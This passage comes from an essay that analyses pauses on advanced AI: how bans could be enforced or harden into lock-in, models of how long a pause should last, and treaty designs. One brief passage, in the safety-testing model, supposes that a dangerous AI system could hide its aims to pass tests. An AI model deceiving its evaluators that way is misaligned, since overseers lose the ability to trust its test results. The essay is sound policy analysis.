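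Other readers thought that a police state might not be necessary. One suggested that if AI had barely advanced by 2230, the most likely explanation would be a strong taboo combined with controls on specialised chips. Another pointed out that human cloning has remained taboo without a police state. Barnett replied that AI is a much harder case:

- Well-funded companies are already trying to build advanced AI, and the rewards would be much greater and come much sooner.
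- Somebody has to train a system only once, and other people can then copy it.
- The same chips have popular uses, such as video games.
- Few people are disgusted by software.

Controls on chips look more promising than a taboo while developers still need enormous data centres, because inspectors can find those. The controls become less useful as developers need less computation. A supporter of an indefinite halt accepted that governments would eventually have to limit how much computing power individuals could own, but expected people to get used to it.

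### Competition between countries

A worldwide ban also needs rival countries to keep cooperating. One of Barnett's readers counted ten powers that could develop advanced AI and gave each a 20 per cent chance of agreeing to stop. If they decided independently, the chance of all ten agreeing would be about one in ten million. Another reader objected that the decisions wouldn't be independent, since every government would have much the same evidence and most would dislike a technology they couldn't control. Assuming independence is a serious error, because the chance would be 20 per cent if all ten always decided alike.

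Keeping the agreement is harder than reaching it, because the more countries stop, the more a single country could gain by continuing. One reader thought rulers would hold back anyway if they believed superintelligence would take power from them, much as they might avoid a biological weapon that could infect their own people. Barnett replied that governments often take risks for growth, as they do with fossil fuels, and that AI offers prosperity as well as military strength.

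Competition is probably the strongest safeguard against permanent stagnation, but it doesn't ensure that a halt ends well. The country that breaks a ban may be the one that worries least about safety. The others may then resume for fear of falling behind, as the United States did when the Soviet Union ended the nuclear test moratorium in 1961.

### Breakout, collapse or lock-in

A ban that survived its first century would still have to survive a very large number of others. Bostrom argued in 2013 that any plateau is likely to end eventually in breakout or collapse. If the chance of either happening were 10 per cent in each century, a plateau would have about a 35 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and about one chance in 38,000 of lasting 10,000. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it could have only about a 0.007 per cent chance of ending in each century.

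This makes an endless plateau unlikely, but a plateau that ends in extinction is still a permanent loss. That conclusion depends on the assumption that the chance of change doesn't fall towards zero over time.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give a reason why it might in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They argue that artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI able to do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could keep an institution stable for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim only that this is feasible, not that it is likely. The institution would need three things:

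- **Goals that don't change.** It could store its goals in the form of complete AI minds and keep many copies in different places. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of error, a majority vote of three is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and a vote of five about 0.001 per cent.
- **Loyal staff.** AI systems could do all the work. The institution could test them often and restore them from earlier versions if their aims began to drift.
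- **No strong rivals.** If most of the world's military and economic powers agreed to set it up, it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from becoming a threat.

The institution's goal could be to ban a technology, and one of their examples is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. They are especially confident that an institution could last for millions of years on Earth if it was willing to accept complete stagnation, because a society that learns nothing new has less reason to change its values.

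A ban on advanced AI is a special case because its enforcers couldn't use advanced AI without breaking it. The table compares the two situations across four things that have brought down governments or changed their aims.

| Cause of change | With advanced AI | Under a worldwide ban on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign pressure | A world government has no foreign rivals | The same, if there is a world government |
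| Ageing and death of leaders | AI systems don't age, and the regime can copy them | Leaders still die, and their successors may disagree with them |
| New technology that favours new values | The regime is too strong for its rivals to benefit | Less of a threat if most other research has also stopped |
| Rebellion by soldiers or officials | Loyal AI systems replace them | The regime still depends on people |

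Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would face no such foreign pressure, though it would still depend on its own soldiers and officials unless advanced AI replaced them. A ban on advanced AI should therefore be less stable than an AI-enforced ban on some other technology.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that AI well below human level in some areas, or even the right combination of other technologies, might be enough to make a halt very stable. Their argument also doesn't depend on superintelligence, so if a ban covered only superintelligence, governments could use human-level AI to enforce it for as long as they liked. Rulers could also exempt themselves from a wider ban. They would need AI that reliably did what they wanted, so somebody would already have solved much of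 the problem that the ban was meant to give people time to solve. Even then, rulers who owed their power to the ban might not want to lift it.

An institution could also become stable gradually, like the dictator in MacAskill and Assadi's example. If there is some chance of lock-in each century, a long plateau could lead to lock-in instead of breakout or collapse. With a 10 per cent chance of breakout per century, and 1 per cent each for collapse and lock-in, lock-in would come first about one time in twelve. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how a plateau that will probably end can still carry a serious risk of lasting for ever.

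### Weak bans and strong bans

People who want a long but temporary ban face a dilemma. A ban is unlikely to become permanent if countries can leave it easily, scientists can criticise it and nobody monitors private life. But one determined government or company could break such a ban, perhaps long before anyone has made the technology safe.

Governments could make the ban harder to break by searching private computers, censoring research and attacking countries that try to leave. The officials enforcing the ban this way would control much of the evidence about whether it was still necessary, and could punish people who argued that it wasn't. If nobody could safely propose repealing the ban, it could stay in place even if the law allowed repeal.

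The dilemma is mildest at first, while dangerous AI still requires large data centres that inspectors can find. As it gets cheaper to build, governments must accept either a greater chance that somebody will break the ban or greater powers to prevent it. By Barnett's reasoning, they could avoid the more extreme powers for a few decades at most.

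## How long should a pause last?

The length of a pause matters because a ban that has to last for generations needs much harsher enforcement than one that lasts a few years. A longer pause gives researchers more time to make the launch safe, but it also leaves more time for other disasters to happen and for the pause to become entrenched. Several models estimate when another year of waiting starts to do more harm than good.

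### Balancing two risks

Bostrom cites a minimalist model by Binder (2021) that contains only two dangers. While humanity waits, something else may destroy it, with a constant background risk of *h* per year. The transition risk starts at *p*<sub>0</sub>, and safety research lowers it by roughly a fraction *r* each year. A successful launch removes the background risk. The model treats all successful outcomes as equally good, so it applies maxipok to the choice of a date:

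1. The chance that humanity survives a wait of *t* years is e<sup>−*ht*</sup>.
2. By then, the transition risk has fallen to *p*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*rt*</sup>.
3. The chance of an OK outcome is therefore e<sup>−*ht*</sup> × (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*rt*</sup>).
4. If the remaining transition risk is *p*, waiting a little longer lowers it at a rate of *r* × *p*. The cost is the chance that a disaster strikes first and prevents a launch that would have succeeded, *h* × (1 − *p*).
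5. These are equal when *p* = *h*/(*h* + *r*), so humanity should launch when the transition risk has fallen to that level.

Suppose the transition risk is 20 per cent today and falls by 5 per cent of its remaining level each year, and the background risk is 0.1 per cent per year. Humanity should then launch when the transition risk reaches about 2 per cent, which takes 46 years.

| Length of the wait | Transition risk at launch | Chance of surviving the wait | Chance of an OK outcome |
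|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 100% | 80% |
| 10 years | 12% | 99% | 87% |
| 46 years | 2% | 96% | 94% |
| 100 years | 0.1% | 90% | 90% |
| 200 years | almost zero | 82% | 82% |

The exact launch date matters less than the formula implies. Any wait between 30 and 70 years comes within one percentage point of the best result, and even a 200-year wait is slightly better than an immediate launch.

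With a constant background risk, a society that never launches will eventually die out. In the model, launching at some point is therefore better than never launching, however dangerous the technology is. That conclusion is weaker if people could reduce the background risk, or reach technological maturity, in some other way.

The model also shows why governments might launch too early. A government that fears defeat in a nuclear war may put its own yearly risk of destruction at 1 per cent, ten times the risk to humanity. With the other numbers unchanged, it would launch after less than four years, at a transition risk of about 17 per cent. If researchers published a technique that immediately cut the risk from 20 to 15 per cent, that government would launch at once. Publishing such a technique could therefore make the world less safe if humanity would otherwise have waited longer.

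### Adding the risk of hardening

Binder's model assumes that people can end a pause whenever they like. Suppose instead that a pause has a chance *k* of becoming permanent each year. Binder's model doesn't include this risk, and the rates are illustrations rather than estimates. Maxipok treats permanent stagnation and extinction as equally bad, so the only change to the formula is that *h* becomes *h* + *k*.

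| Yearly chance of hardening | Best length of pause | Transition risk at launch | Chance of an OK outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 years | 2% | 94% |
| 0.1% | 33 years | 4% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 12 years | 11% | 83% |
| 1% | 2 years | 18% | 80% |
| More than about 1.15% | no pause | 20% | 80% |

At 1 per cent per year, the two-year pause is barely worthwhile, since it raises the chance of an OK outcome by about a tenth of a percentage point. But a long pause still makes sense for people who think the launch is more dangerous. If the transition risk starts at 50 per cent instead of 20, the best pause with the same rate of hardening lasts about 20 years and raises the chance of an OK outcome from 50 to 65 per cent.

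In the table, every hardened pause is a total loss. If half of them eventually ended in a successful launch, the best pause in the fourth row would last 14 years instead of two.

The calculation assumes that each extra year of a pause adds to the danger of hardening, as it would if officials gradually lost interest in reviewing a ban. A yearly risk like this is a reason to keep the pause short. But the main danger might come from imposing the ban at all, perhaps because the campaign for it permanently stigmatizes the technology. This one-off risk is a reason not to start a pause, but it doesn't affect the best length, because people have already run the risk by the time the pause begins. With no yearly risk, a 46-year pause would still be better than an immediate launch if the one-off chance of hardening was below about 15 per cent.

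### When no date is best

Without background risk or hardening, the formula gives no optimal pause length. The transition risk keeps falling but never reaches zero, so a later launch date is always better. But never launching is the worst choice, because it means permanent stagnation.

Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a puzzle with the same structure, which John Pollock published in the philosophy journal *Noûs* in 1983. A bottle of EverBetter Wine improves forever, and its owner must decide when to drink it. Whatever day she chooses, she would have done better to wait, but if she always waits, she never drinks it. Unlike the people in Bostrom's account of procrastination, she never changes her mind about what she wants, so her problem isn't weakness of will.

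She can avoid waiting forever by deciding in advance how good the wine has to be before she drinks it. People could likewise set an acceptable level of transition risk and launch when the risk falls to that level. In the example, it falls to 1 per cent after 60 years and 0.1 per cent after 106. Nothing in the model makes either level the right one, but launching at either is far better than never launching.

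If waiting causes any loss, however small, there is also again a best date to end the pause. A background risk of one in a million per year puts that date about 184 years away. Even with no such risk, the tiny loss from delay that Bostrom described in "Astronomical Waste" would put it about 320 years away. In practice, losses this small would give people little reason to end the pause. With the one-in-a-million risk, extending the pause from 100 years to 184 raises the chance of success by only about a tenth of a percentage point. A small chance of the pause hardening into lasting stagnation during those 84 years would outweigh that gain.

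### Years of life for people alive now

Each year of waiting harms people alive now much more than humanity as a whole, because many of them will die before the launch of superintelligence even if humanity survives. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom counts only these people and asks which launch date gives them the most years of life. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, which corresponds to a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. After a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 per cent, the same as for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. They would then live for another 1,400 years on average.

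His simplest version offers a choice between launching now and never launching. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

*x* < 97 per cent

If the technology added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 per cent. When a reader objected to the 97 per cent figure, Bostrom replied that he hadn't meant to call such a risk acceptable. The calculation shows only which choice gives a higher life expectancy.

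The timing version works much like Binder's. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly risk of death before a launch and *m*<sub>1</sub> the risk after a successful one. The best wait is:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

If the result is negative, people should launch at once. If safety research cuts the transition risk by 10 per cent a year, *r* is about 0.105. People should then wait about nine years if the starting risk is 50 per cent, and about eight months if it is 20 per cent. In both cases, the chance that everyone will die is still 19 per cent at launch.

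The best pause is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by only 1 per cent a year, people should launch immediately, because too many of them would die waiting for it to fall very far. If it falls by 10 per cent a year, they should wait about nine years. If it falls by 50 per cent a year, they should wait about four years, because the safety work is soon done.

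Bostrom then adds other features of how people value their lives. The table adds them one at a time, with the transition risk still falling by 10 per cent a year.

| What the model includes | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after the launch is also twice as good | none | 6.7 years |
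| Each extra year of life also adds less than the one before | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The formula is not very sensitive to the figure of 1,400 years, which one reader complained was arbitrary. The reader claimed that a million years would have made the model recommend an immediate launch in nearly every case, but even if a successful launch made people immortal, the wait in the first row would fall only from 9.4 years to 9.1. When the gain in lifespan is already enormous, people mainly want the best chance of living to receive it, and a larger gain doesn't change how to get that chance.

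### Pausing when the system exists

So far, safety research has made steady progress. Bostrom thinks it would speed up when researchers had a finished AGI system to study, and slow down as they solved the easier problems. He assumes these rates:

| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in transition risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before AGI exists, when researchers study weaker systems | 0 to 20 years | 5% or 10% |
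| First months with the finished system | about 4 months | 70% |
| The year after that | 1 year | 25% |
| A period of slower progress | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| Long-term basic research | no limit | 2% |

If AGI already existed and the slower period brought 5 per cent a year, the best pause would last about four months for a starting risk of 5 per cent, 1.3 years for 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years for 80 per cent or more. Each pause would end just as a stage ends and progress slows.

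Bostrom also lets people choose how quickly to reach AGI. Suppose it would normally take ten years, with the risk starting at 50 per cent and falling by 5 per cent a year in the meantime. The best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build AGI immediately, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years.

The advice to pause late has more support than the advice to hurry until then. Researchers can probably learn more from the real system than from its predecessors, so a late pause should be more productive than an early one. But the advice to hurry assumes that they would progress just as fast with the finished system if they had no time to prepare for it. It also assumes that whoever reaches AGI first can still stop. Bostrom himself says that the leading developers are at most a few months ahead of their competitors, and the first stage of rapid progress alone takes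 about four months.

His last model adds safety tests. People don't know the system's risk of causing a catastrophe when it first became available, and consider seven values between 1 and 99 per cent equally likely. They test the system each time research has cut the remaining risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing a test equals its risk at the time. By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50 to 40 per cent. Under Bayes' rule, a pass lowers it to about 24 per cent and a failure raises it to about 64 per cent.

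People then need a policy that depends on the test results, rather than a fixed launch date. If AGI exists now and the slower period brings safety progress of 5 per cent a year, the average wait is 1.4 years for a system whose true risk was 1 per cent, and 8.9 years for one whose true risk was 99 per cent. Across all systems, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 23 to 21 per cent. If the slower period brings progress of 10 per cent a year, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk at launch. People are better off in both cases because they launch the safer systems sooner and hold back the more dangerous ones.

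This is quasi-option value again, and as Bostrom notes, it depends on decision-makers acting on the results. The model's tests may also be more reliable than real ones, because a dangerous system that could hide its aims, as Barnett fears, would pass more often than it does in the model.

### Objections to counting only existing people

In *Full speed ahead!*, one of the angriest replies, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that the world should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying would follow if only existing people mattered. Haggstrom holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving the one that includes future generations for later.

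The paper gives both sides some support. Bostrom says several times that his results don't imply any particular policy and that he has set future generations aside. But he doesn't repeat the second caveat when he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. The comparison suits a person who will die without treatment, but not humanity, which can outlive all its present members.

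Haggstrom also doubts that people have the preferences the model assumes. He expects most would reject even a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. A person could accept every number in the model and still agree with this objection, because knowing the best time to launch doesn't give a developer permission to do it.

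Readers who discussed the paper online made the related point that people want their children to live happily and the world not to end, and that the calculation includes neither wish as a separate value. Bostrom answered that concern for children is a reason to wait longer, but concern for elderly parents is a reason to hurry. He thought the wish for humanity to continue belonged in the impersonal analysis, which he had left aside. He defended studying one moral view at a time because that view might be part of a more plausible combination. He also argued that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. One critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

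Even a modest concern for future generations lengthens the pause. One reader altered Bostrom's model so that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy to make the launch safer. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, they would wait almost 20 years instead of nine, and the chance of extinction at launch would fall from 19 to about 6 per cent. Bostrom's short waits therefore depend on giving future generations almost no weight, not just less weight than people alive today.

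Another reader pointed out that two bargains are equally good under the simplest model. In one, there is a 97 per cent chance that everybody dies and a 3 per cent chance that everybody lives for 1,400 years. In the other, 97 per cent of people are certain to die and the rest live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would be horrified by the second bargain, even though it guarantees survivors who can have descendants. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that the second bargain also produces extreme inequality. These distinctions are reasonable, but they don't explain why the first bargain would be a good one.

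Readers asked why the main models leave out other ways to lengthen life. Bostrom considers a medical breakthrough that lowers the death rate to its post-launch level before AGI is launched. If AGI exists now, carries a 50 per cent risk and people discount later years by 3 per cent a year, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3. With a discount rate of 1.5 per cent, it rises to about 15 years. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. In the discussion, he agreed that a breakthrough would justify a longer wait, but said that progress in this kind of medicine had been slow.

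### Growth against survival

Economists usually measure the benefits of a technology in income rather than years of life, and people can be much less willing to take risks for income than for longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that, each year it runs, raises consumption by 10 per cent but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. People can switch it off at any time and keep the standard of living they have reached. Jones asks how long they should run it.

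The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists describe this with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2 or more, well-being has an upper limit. Jones starts from an estimate that Americans value a year of life at about six times their yearly consumption. They should run the AI until that ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is ten:

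- If γ is 1, they should run it for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and there is a one-in-three chance that everybody dies.
- If γ is 2, they should run it for four and a half years. Consumption rises by 57 per cent, and the chance that everybody dies is 4 per cent.

If the AI were twice as dangerous, they should never switch it on in either case.

In Jones's simple model, the best policy ends with a permanent halt, once people are rich enough to stop taking the risk. Under maxipok, that halt would be an existential catastrophe if humanity could not reach maturity without the AI. People in Jones's model can protect themselves only by switching the AI off, whereas in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model they can buy safety as they get richer.

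Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk at adoption. The table shows the highest extinction risk that people should accept.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The second row shows why unlimited wealth is worth so little. On the scale that fits Jones's numbers, well-being is 6 today and can never exceed 7. A person who could get from 6 to 7 only by gambling should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death. Ordinary growth will gradually provide much of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7 per cent.

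If AI doubled life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the acceptable risk would rise to more than a quarter, because people would get more years at a high level of well-being, and those years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. This is also the main reason Bostrom's thresholds are so high. He lets extra years lose some value, but only slowly. In his main estimate, before any discounting, a 1,400-year life is worth about 14 times as much as a 40-year one, though it is 35 times as long.

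In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. With γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 per cent if AI doesn't lengthen lives, because more is at stake. If AI halves the death rate, it raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because the longer lives of all future generations then count too. But the second result assumes that people who refuse the AI now will never get those longer lives. Jones says that delaying until the technology is safer may be better, and that his thresholds apply once nobody can lower the risk further. They can therefore help decide whether to launch at the end of a pause, but not how long the pause should be.

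Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. He accepts that many people would disagree and that their view could justify more caution.

### Why the answers differ

Binder's and Bostrom's answers differ mostly because they count different risks from a year's delay. If the aim is for humanity to survive, the risk that matters is a background risk of perhaps 0.1 per cent. If the aim is for people alive now to live as long as possible, it is their own 2.5 per cent chance of dying that year. The table applies both aims to a transition risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, and shows how each answer changes if a pause has a 1 per cent chance each year of turning into lasting stagnation.

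| Starting risk | Humanity's survival, no hardening | Humanity's survival, 1% hardening | Existing people's years of life, no hardening | Existing people's years of life, 1% hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 years | no pause | no pause | no pause |
| 20% | 29 years | 7 years | 8 months | no pause |
| 50% | 38 years | 16 years | 9 years | 7 years |

The risk that a pause hardens into permanent stagnation takes decades off the pause that is best for humanity, but much less off the one best for existing people, who already had a strong reason not to wait. Permanent stagnation would also harm existing people less, since they would still have the 40 years of life they expected. The risk therefore matters most to those who care about the distant future, who would otherwise have the strongest case for a long pause.

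The pattern of safety progress can matter just as much. On Bostrom's schedule for a system that already exists and carries a 50 per cent risk, the best pause in his own model lasts 1.3 years. If humanity's survival is the only aim, the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year and pauses never harden, the same schedule justifies a pause of about 78 years, most of it spent on slow basic research. With a 1 per cent yearly chance of hardening, the best pause lasts 6.3 years and ends when that slow research would begin. So people who reject Bostrom's focus on existing people may still agree with him that a pause should come late and be fairly short, if they think hardening is likely enough.

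All these models take the rate of safety progress as given, but it depends partly on the kind of halt. A ban that stops developers from building advanced systems also stops safety researchers from studying them. Suppose that, under such a ban, the 20 per cent transition risk in the first example fell by only 1 per cent a year instead of 5. Without hardening, the best pause would lengthen from 46 years to 79. But any yearly chance of hardening above about 0.15 per cent would make an immediate launch better than a pause of any length.

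## Can a halt be designed to keep both choices open?

People who pause a technology want to stay free either to launch it later or to give it up. That freedom is worth having only if whoever is in charge at the end can use it well. In the technology example, waiting to learn the truth is worth 65 if those in charge act on what they learn, 5 if they launch regardless, and −5 if they never launch. If the three cases are equally likely, waiting is worth about 22 on average, still better than the 10 from launching now. But if permanent stagnation is as bad as a disastrous launch, the value when those in charge never launch falls to −205, and the average falls to −45.

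The designers of a halt can't choose who will be in charge decades later, but they can influence what those people will know, what they will have to decide, and what will happen if they do nothing.

### The long reflection

The most ambitious argument for a long wait comes from doubts about morality. MacAskill points out that thoughtful people in the past were confident of views we now find abominable. Aristotle, for example, believed that some people could have good things in life only if others were slaves. MacAskill thinks we are probably making mistakes just as serious, so he wants humanity to work out what is valuable before it does anything irreversible on a huge scale, such as settling other star systems. He calls this period the long reflection. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) includes one interview in which MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating these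 questions for 10,000 years, and another in which he suggests perhaps a million years. The philosopher Toby Ord proposes centuries or more, according to the EA Forum's *Long reflection*.

On the total view, the delay itself would do little harm. A million years is 0.1 per cent of a billion-year future, so the wait would be worthwhile if it made the rest of that future slightly more than 0.1 per cent better. But humanity also has to survive the wait. A 99 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 years would require a yearly risk of catastrophe of about one in a million, a thousandth of the *Stern Review*'s figure. The same chance of surviving a million years would require a yearly risk of about one in 100 million.

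MacAskill allows for this by beginning the long reflection only after people have reduced the risk of extinction almost to zero. He expects them to have much better technology by then, perhaps including AI systems that run the economy. In a passage that *For A Deep Reflection* quotes, Ord also puts the reflection after humanity has achieved what he calls existential security. The long reflection is therefore mainly a reason to delay irreversible uses of mature technology. It is a much weaker reason to stop developing technology before it matures, because people would have to reflect for centuries while other dangers continued.

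Critics also doubt that a long wait would improve people's judgement. Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, argues that restricting physical progress could make people less rational and less capable of moral progress. In war and trade, people suffer for misunderstanding the world, and a society without such pressures might lose the habit of checking its beliefs. Japan shut itself off from most of the world for two centuries without making any great intellectual advance as a result. One historical case is weak evidence, and mathematicians have made progress for centuries without much outside pressure. However, they can check each other's proofs, and there is no agreed way to check a moral conclusion.

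Values could also change suddenly. In online discussions, one participant feared that something like China's Cultural Revolution might happen during a deliberate pause on building AGI. Another expected such episodes to pass and longer trends, such as the rejection of slavery, to resume. Even a short episode could do permanent damage if fanatics made an irreversible decision while in power. Requiring broad agreement over several decades for such decisions would give some protection, as long as the fanatics could not abolish the rule.

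MacAskill wants people to commit to as little as possible in advance. He thinks it would be reckless to tell a highly intelligent AI to find out what is right and then do it. He would prefer AI systems to offer arguments while humans make the decisions, at least at first.

### Who would use the option?

Lukas Gloor, in an essay that MichaelA quotes, objects that the people who make the decision may not be the ones who reflected on it. He was responding to the argument that even people who fear a future of terrible suffering should want to prevent extinction, because our descendants could study the question and decide not to settle space. Gloor replied that they would use this option well only if careful and compassionate people were in control, and in that case most of the bad futures would already have been avoided. He is more worried about futures in which events pass a point of no return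 by accident.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that careful people control the future, and that they would discover in one case out of five that expanding into space would be a mistake. Suppose that under anyone else's control, expansion turns out badly half the time and nobody stops it. The option then prevents a bad outcome in 8 per cent of cases, while 30 per cent still turn out badly. Gloor accepts that the option is worth something, partly because our descendants will know more than we do.

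Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz were more optimistic. They argued in a 2018 essay that preventing extinction makes the future better on balance, partly because later generations could choose differently. In a 2021 critique, Anthony DiGiovanni was more pessimistic about what humanity would do with a long future, and gave more weight to moral views that put preventing suffering first.

The same problem affects pauses, because the officials most likely to end a pause at the right time are also the most likely to have handled the technology carefully without one. But using a pause to learn about safety takes less altruism than using it to learn about morality. Even a selfish ruler has a reason to find out whether a machine will kill him, while only someone who cares about strangers has much reason to find out whether it would be bad for them. The option to launch later is therefore most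 secure when the main question is technical and the people in charge would share the consequences of a mistake.

### Three forms of pause

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of pause by who imposes them. The forms differ in how long they can last and what has to happen for them to end.

| Form | How long it can last | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| A leading developer uses up its lead | Until a competitor catches up | By itself |
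| A government imposes a moratorium | Longer, though foreign developers may continue | The government lifts it |
| Countries agree on a prohibition | As long as they keep to it | They agree to lift it, or it breaks down |

Bostrom expects the leading developer's pause to end as more developers reach the same level, even if very clear evidence of danger persuades a competitor that catches up to stop too. The pause therefore hardly needs an exit plan, but it may be much too short.

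Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in 2025. They roughly estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, they thought the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

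In Bostrom's model, the best pause with a finished system often lasted 1.3 years. A six-month lead would cover the first four months, when safety research goes fastest, but only two months of the productive year that follows. So even this fairly short pause would probably need the limited agreement between the two governments that he suggests.

A government could also let developers launch once they had met a safety standard. Bostrom thinks this might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that officials would struggle to write sensible criteria precisely enough.

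In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) suggest that the United States could stop first and use its lead to negotiate an international halt. (This is Peter Barnett of MIRI, not the Barnett who wrote about indefinite pauses.) Stopping first would be a sacrifice, so it would show other governments that the United States took the danger seriously. Barnett and Scher want the short pause to prepare for a moratorium that might last decades. People worried about stagnation would want the short pause to prepare for a restart as well.

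### Do expiry dates lead to real reviews?

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Supporters hope that the date will force people to look at the evidence again. In practice, it forces legislators to vote, which they can do without reviewing the evidence.

In 1976, Colorado passed the first general sunset law for American state agencies, under which each agency would close unless the legislature voted to keep it. More than 30 states followed within about five years. Around a third of these states later repealed or suspended their laws because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies. Texas kept its system, which has a permanent commission with its own staff, and has abolished or merged more than 90 agencies since the late 1970s.

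Congress put expiry dates on 16 of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent and gave the other two a new date, which it later extended several times. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using one of these two powers to collect telephone records in bulk. When the two powers came up for renewal in 2015, Congress renewed them but ended the bulk collection, and in 2020 it let them expire. The expiry dates made little difference for years, but they gave critics a chance to act once new information came out.

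A useful restriction can also lapse because its supporters lack the votes to renew it. In 1994, Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years, and the ban expired in 2004 even though polls showed most Americans wanted to keep it.

The closest precedent for a worldwide AI ban is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years. As the term neared its end, some developing countries argued that the treaty would then expire automatically. Graham's *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* argued from the treaty's text and negotiating history that it would not. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, and they have not had to decide whether to renew it since. If the parties to a halt can permanently remove its expiry date, the date may therefore lead to only one serious review.

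These cases aren't a random sample, but they suggest that an expiry date works best when somebody has the staff and the duty to prepare a review. Otherwise renewal can become routine, as it has with the genome-editing ban.

### Could a halt expire too early?

Scher and colleagues object to short halts for a different reason. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard it will be to make superintelligence safe. They want an agreement that allows for a long halt, even if world leaders later decide that a shorter one is enough. If governments agreed to only five years, they might have to renegotiate when they trusted each other less.

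Whether to include an expiry date therefore depends on which mistake would be worse. Suppose that officials ignore all the evidence, so the default decides. Either the halt lapses and somebody launches, or it continues for ever. With the payoffs from the technology example, the results are:

| Chance that the technology is dangerous | Value of permanent stagnation | If the halt lapses | If it continues |
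|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| 30% | −200 | 5 | −205 |
| 90% | 0 | −175 | −5 |
| 90% | −200 | −175 | −205 |

An expiry date could be disastrous in the third row, and omitting one could be disastrous in the second. Someone who expects a launch to kill everyone, but thinks permanent stagnation would be tolerable, has good reason to want a ban with no expiry date. In the last row, the halt should lapse even though the technology is probably dangerous, because giving up the technology is as bad as a failed launch.

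The table exaggerates the danger of expiry in one respect. When a halt lapses, developers still need time to build the technology, and governments can stop them again before they finish. If building it takes five years, governments can correct the mistake of setting the expiry date too early. If chips and algorithms have improved so much during the halt that building it takes only a few months, governments may not be able to act in time.

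Governments could also make renewing a halt easier than passing a new ban. For example, a halt might last ten years at a time and be renewable by a simple majority vote after an independent review is published. Opponents couldn't end it just by blocking a new treaty, and supporters would have to defend it in public at each renewal.

### Research during the halt

A halt has quasi-option value only if people learn something, so its rules on research matter as much as its length. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of its agreement describes these limits on training new models, measured by the number of arithmetic operations:

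- Below 10<sup>22</sup>, developers need no permission.
- From 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup>, they need approval, and inspectors watch the training.
- Above 10<sup>24</sup>, governments forbid training, except for some specialised systems such as medical ones.

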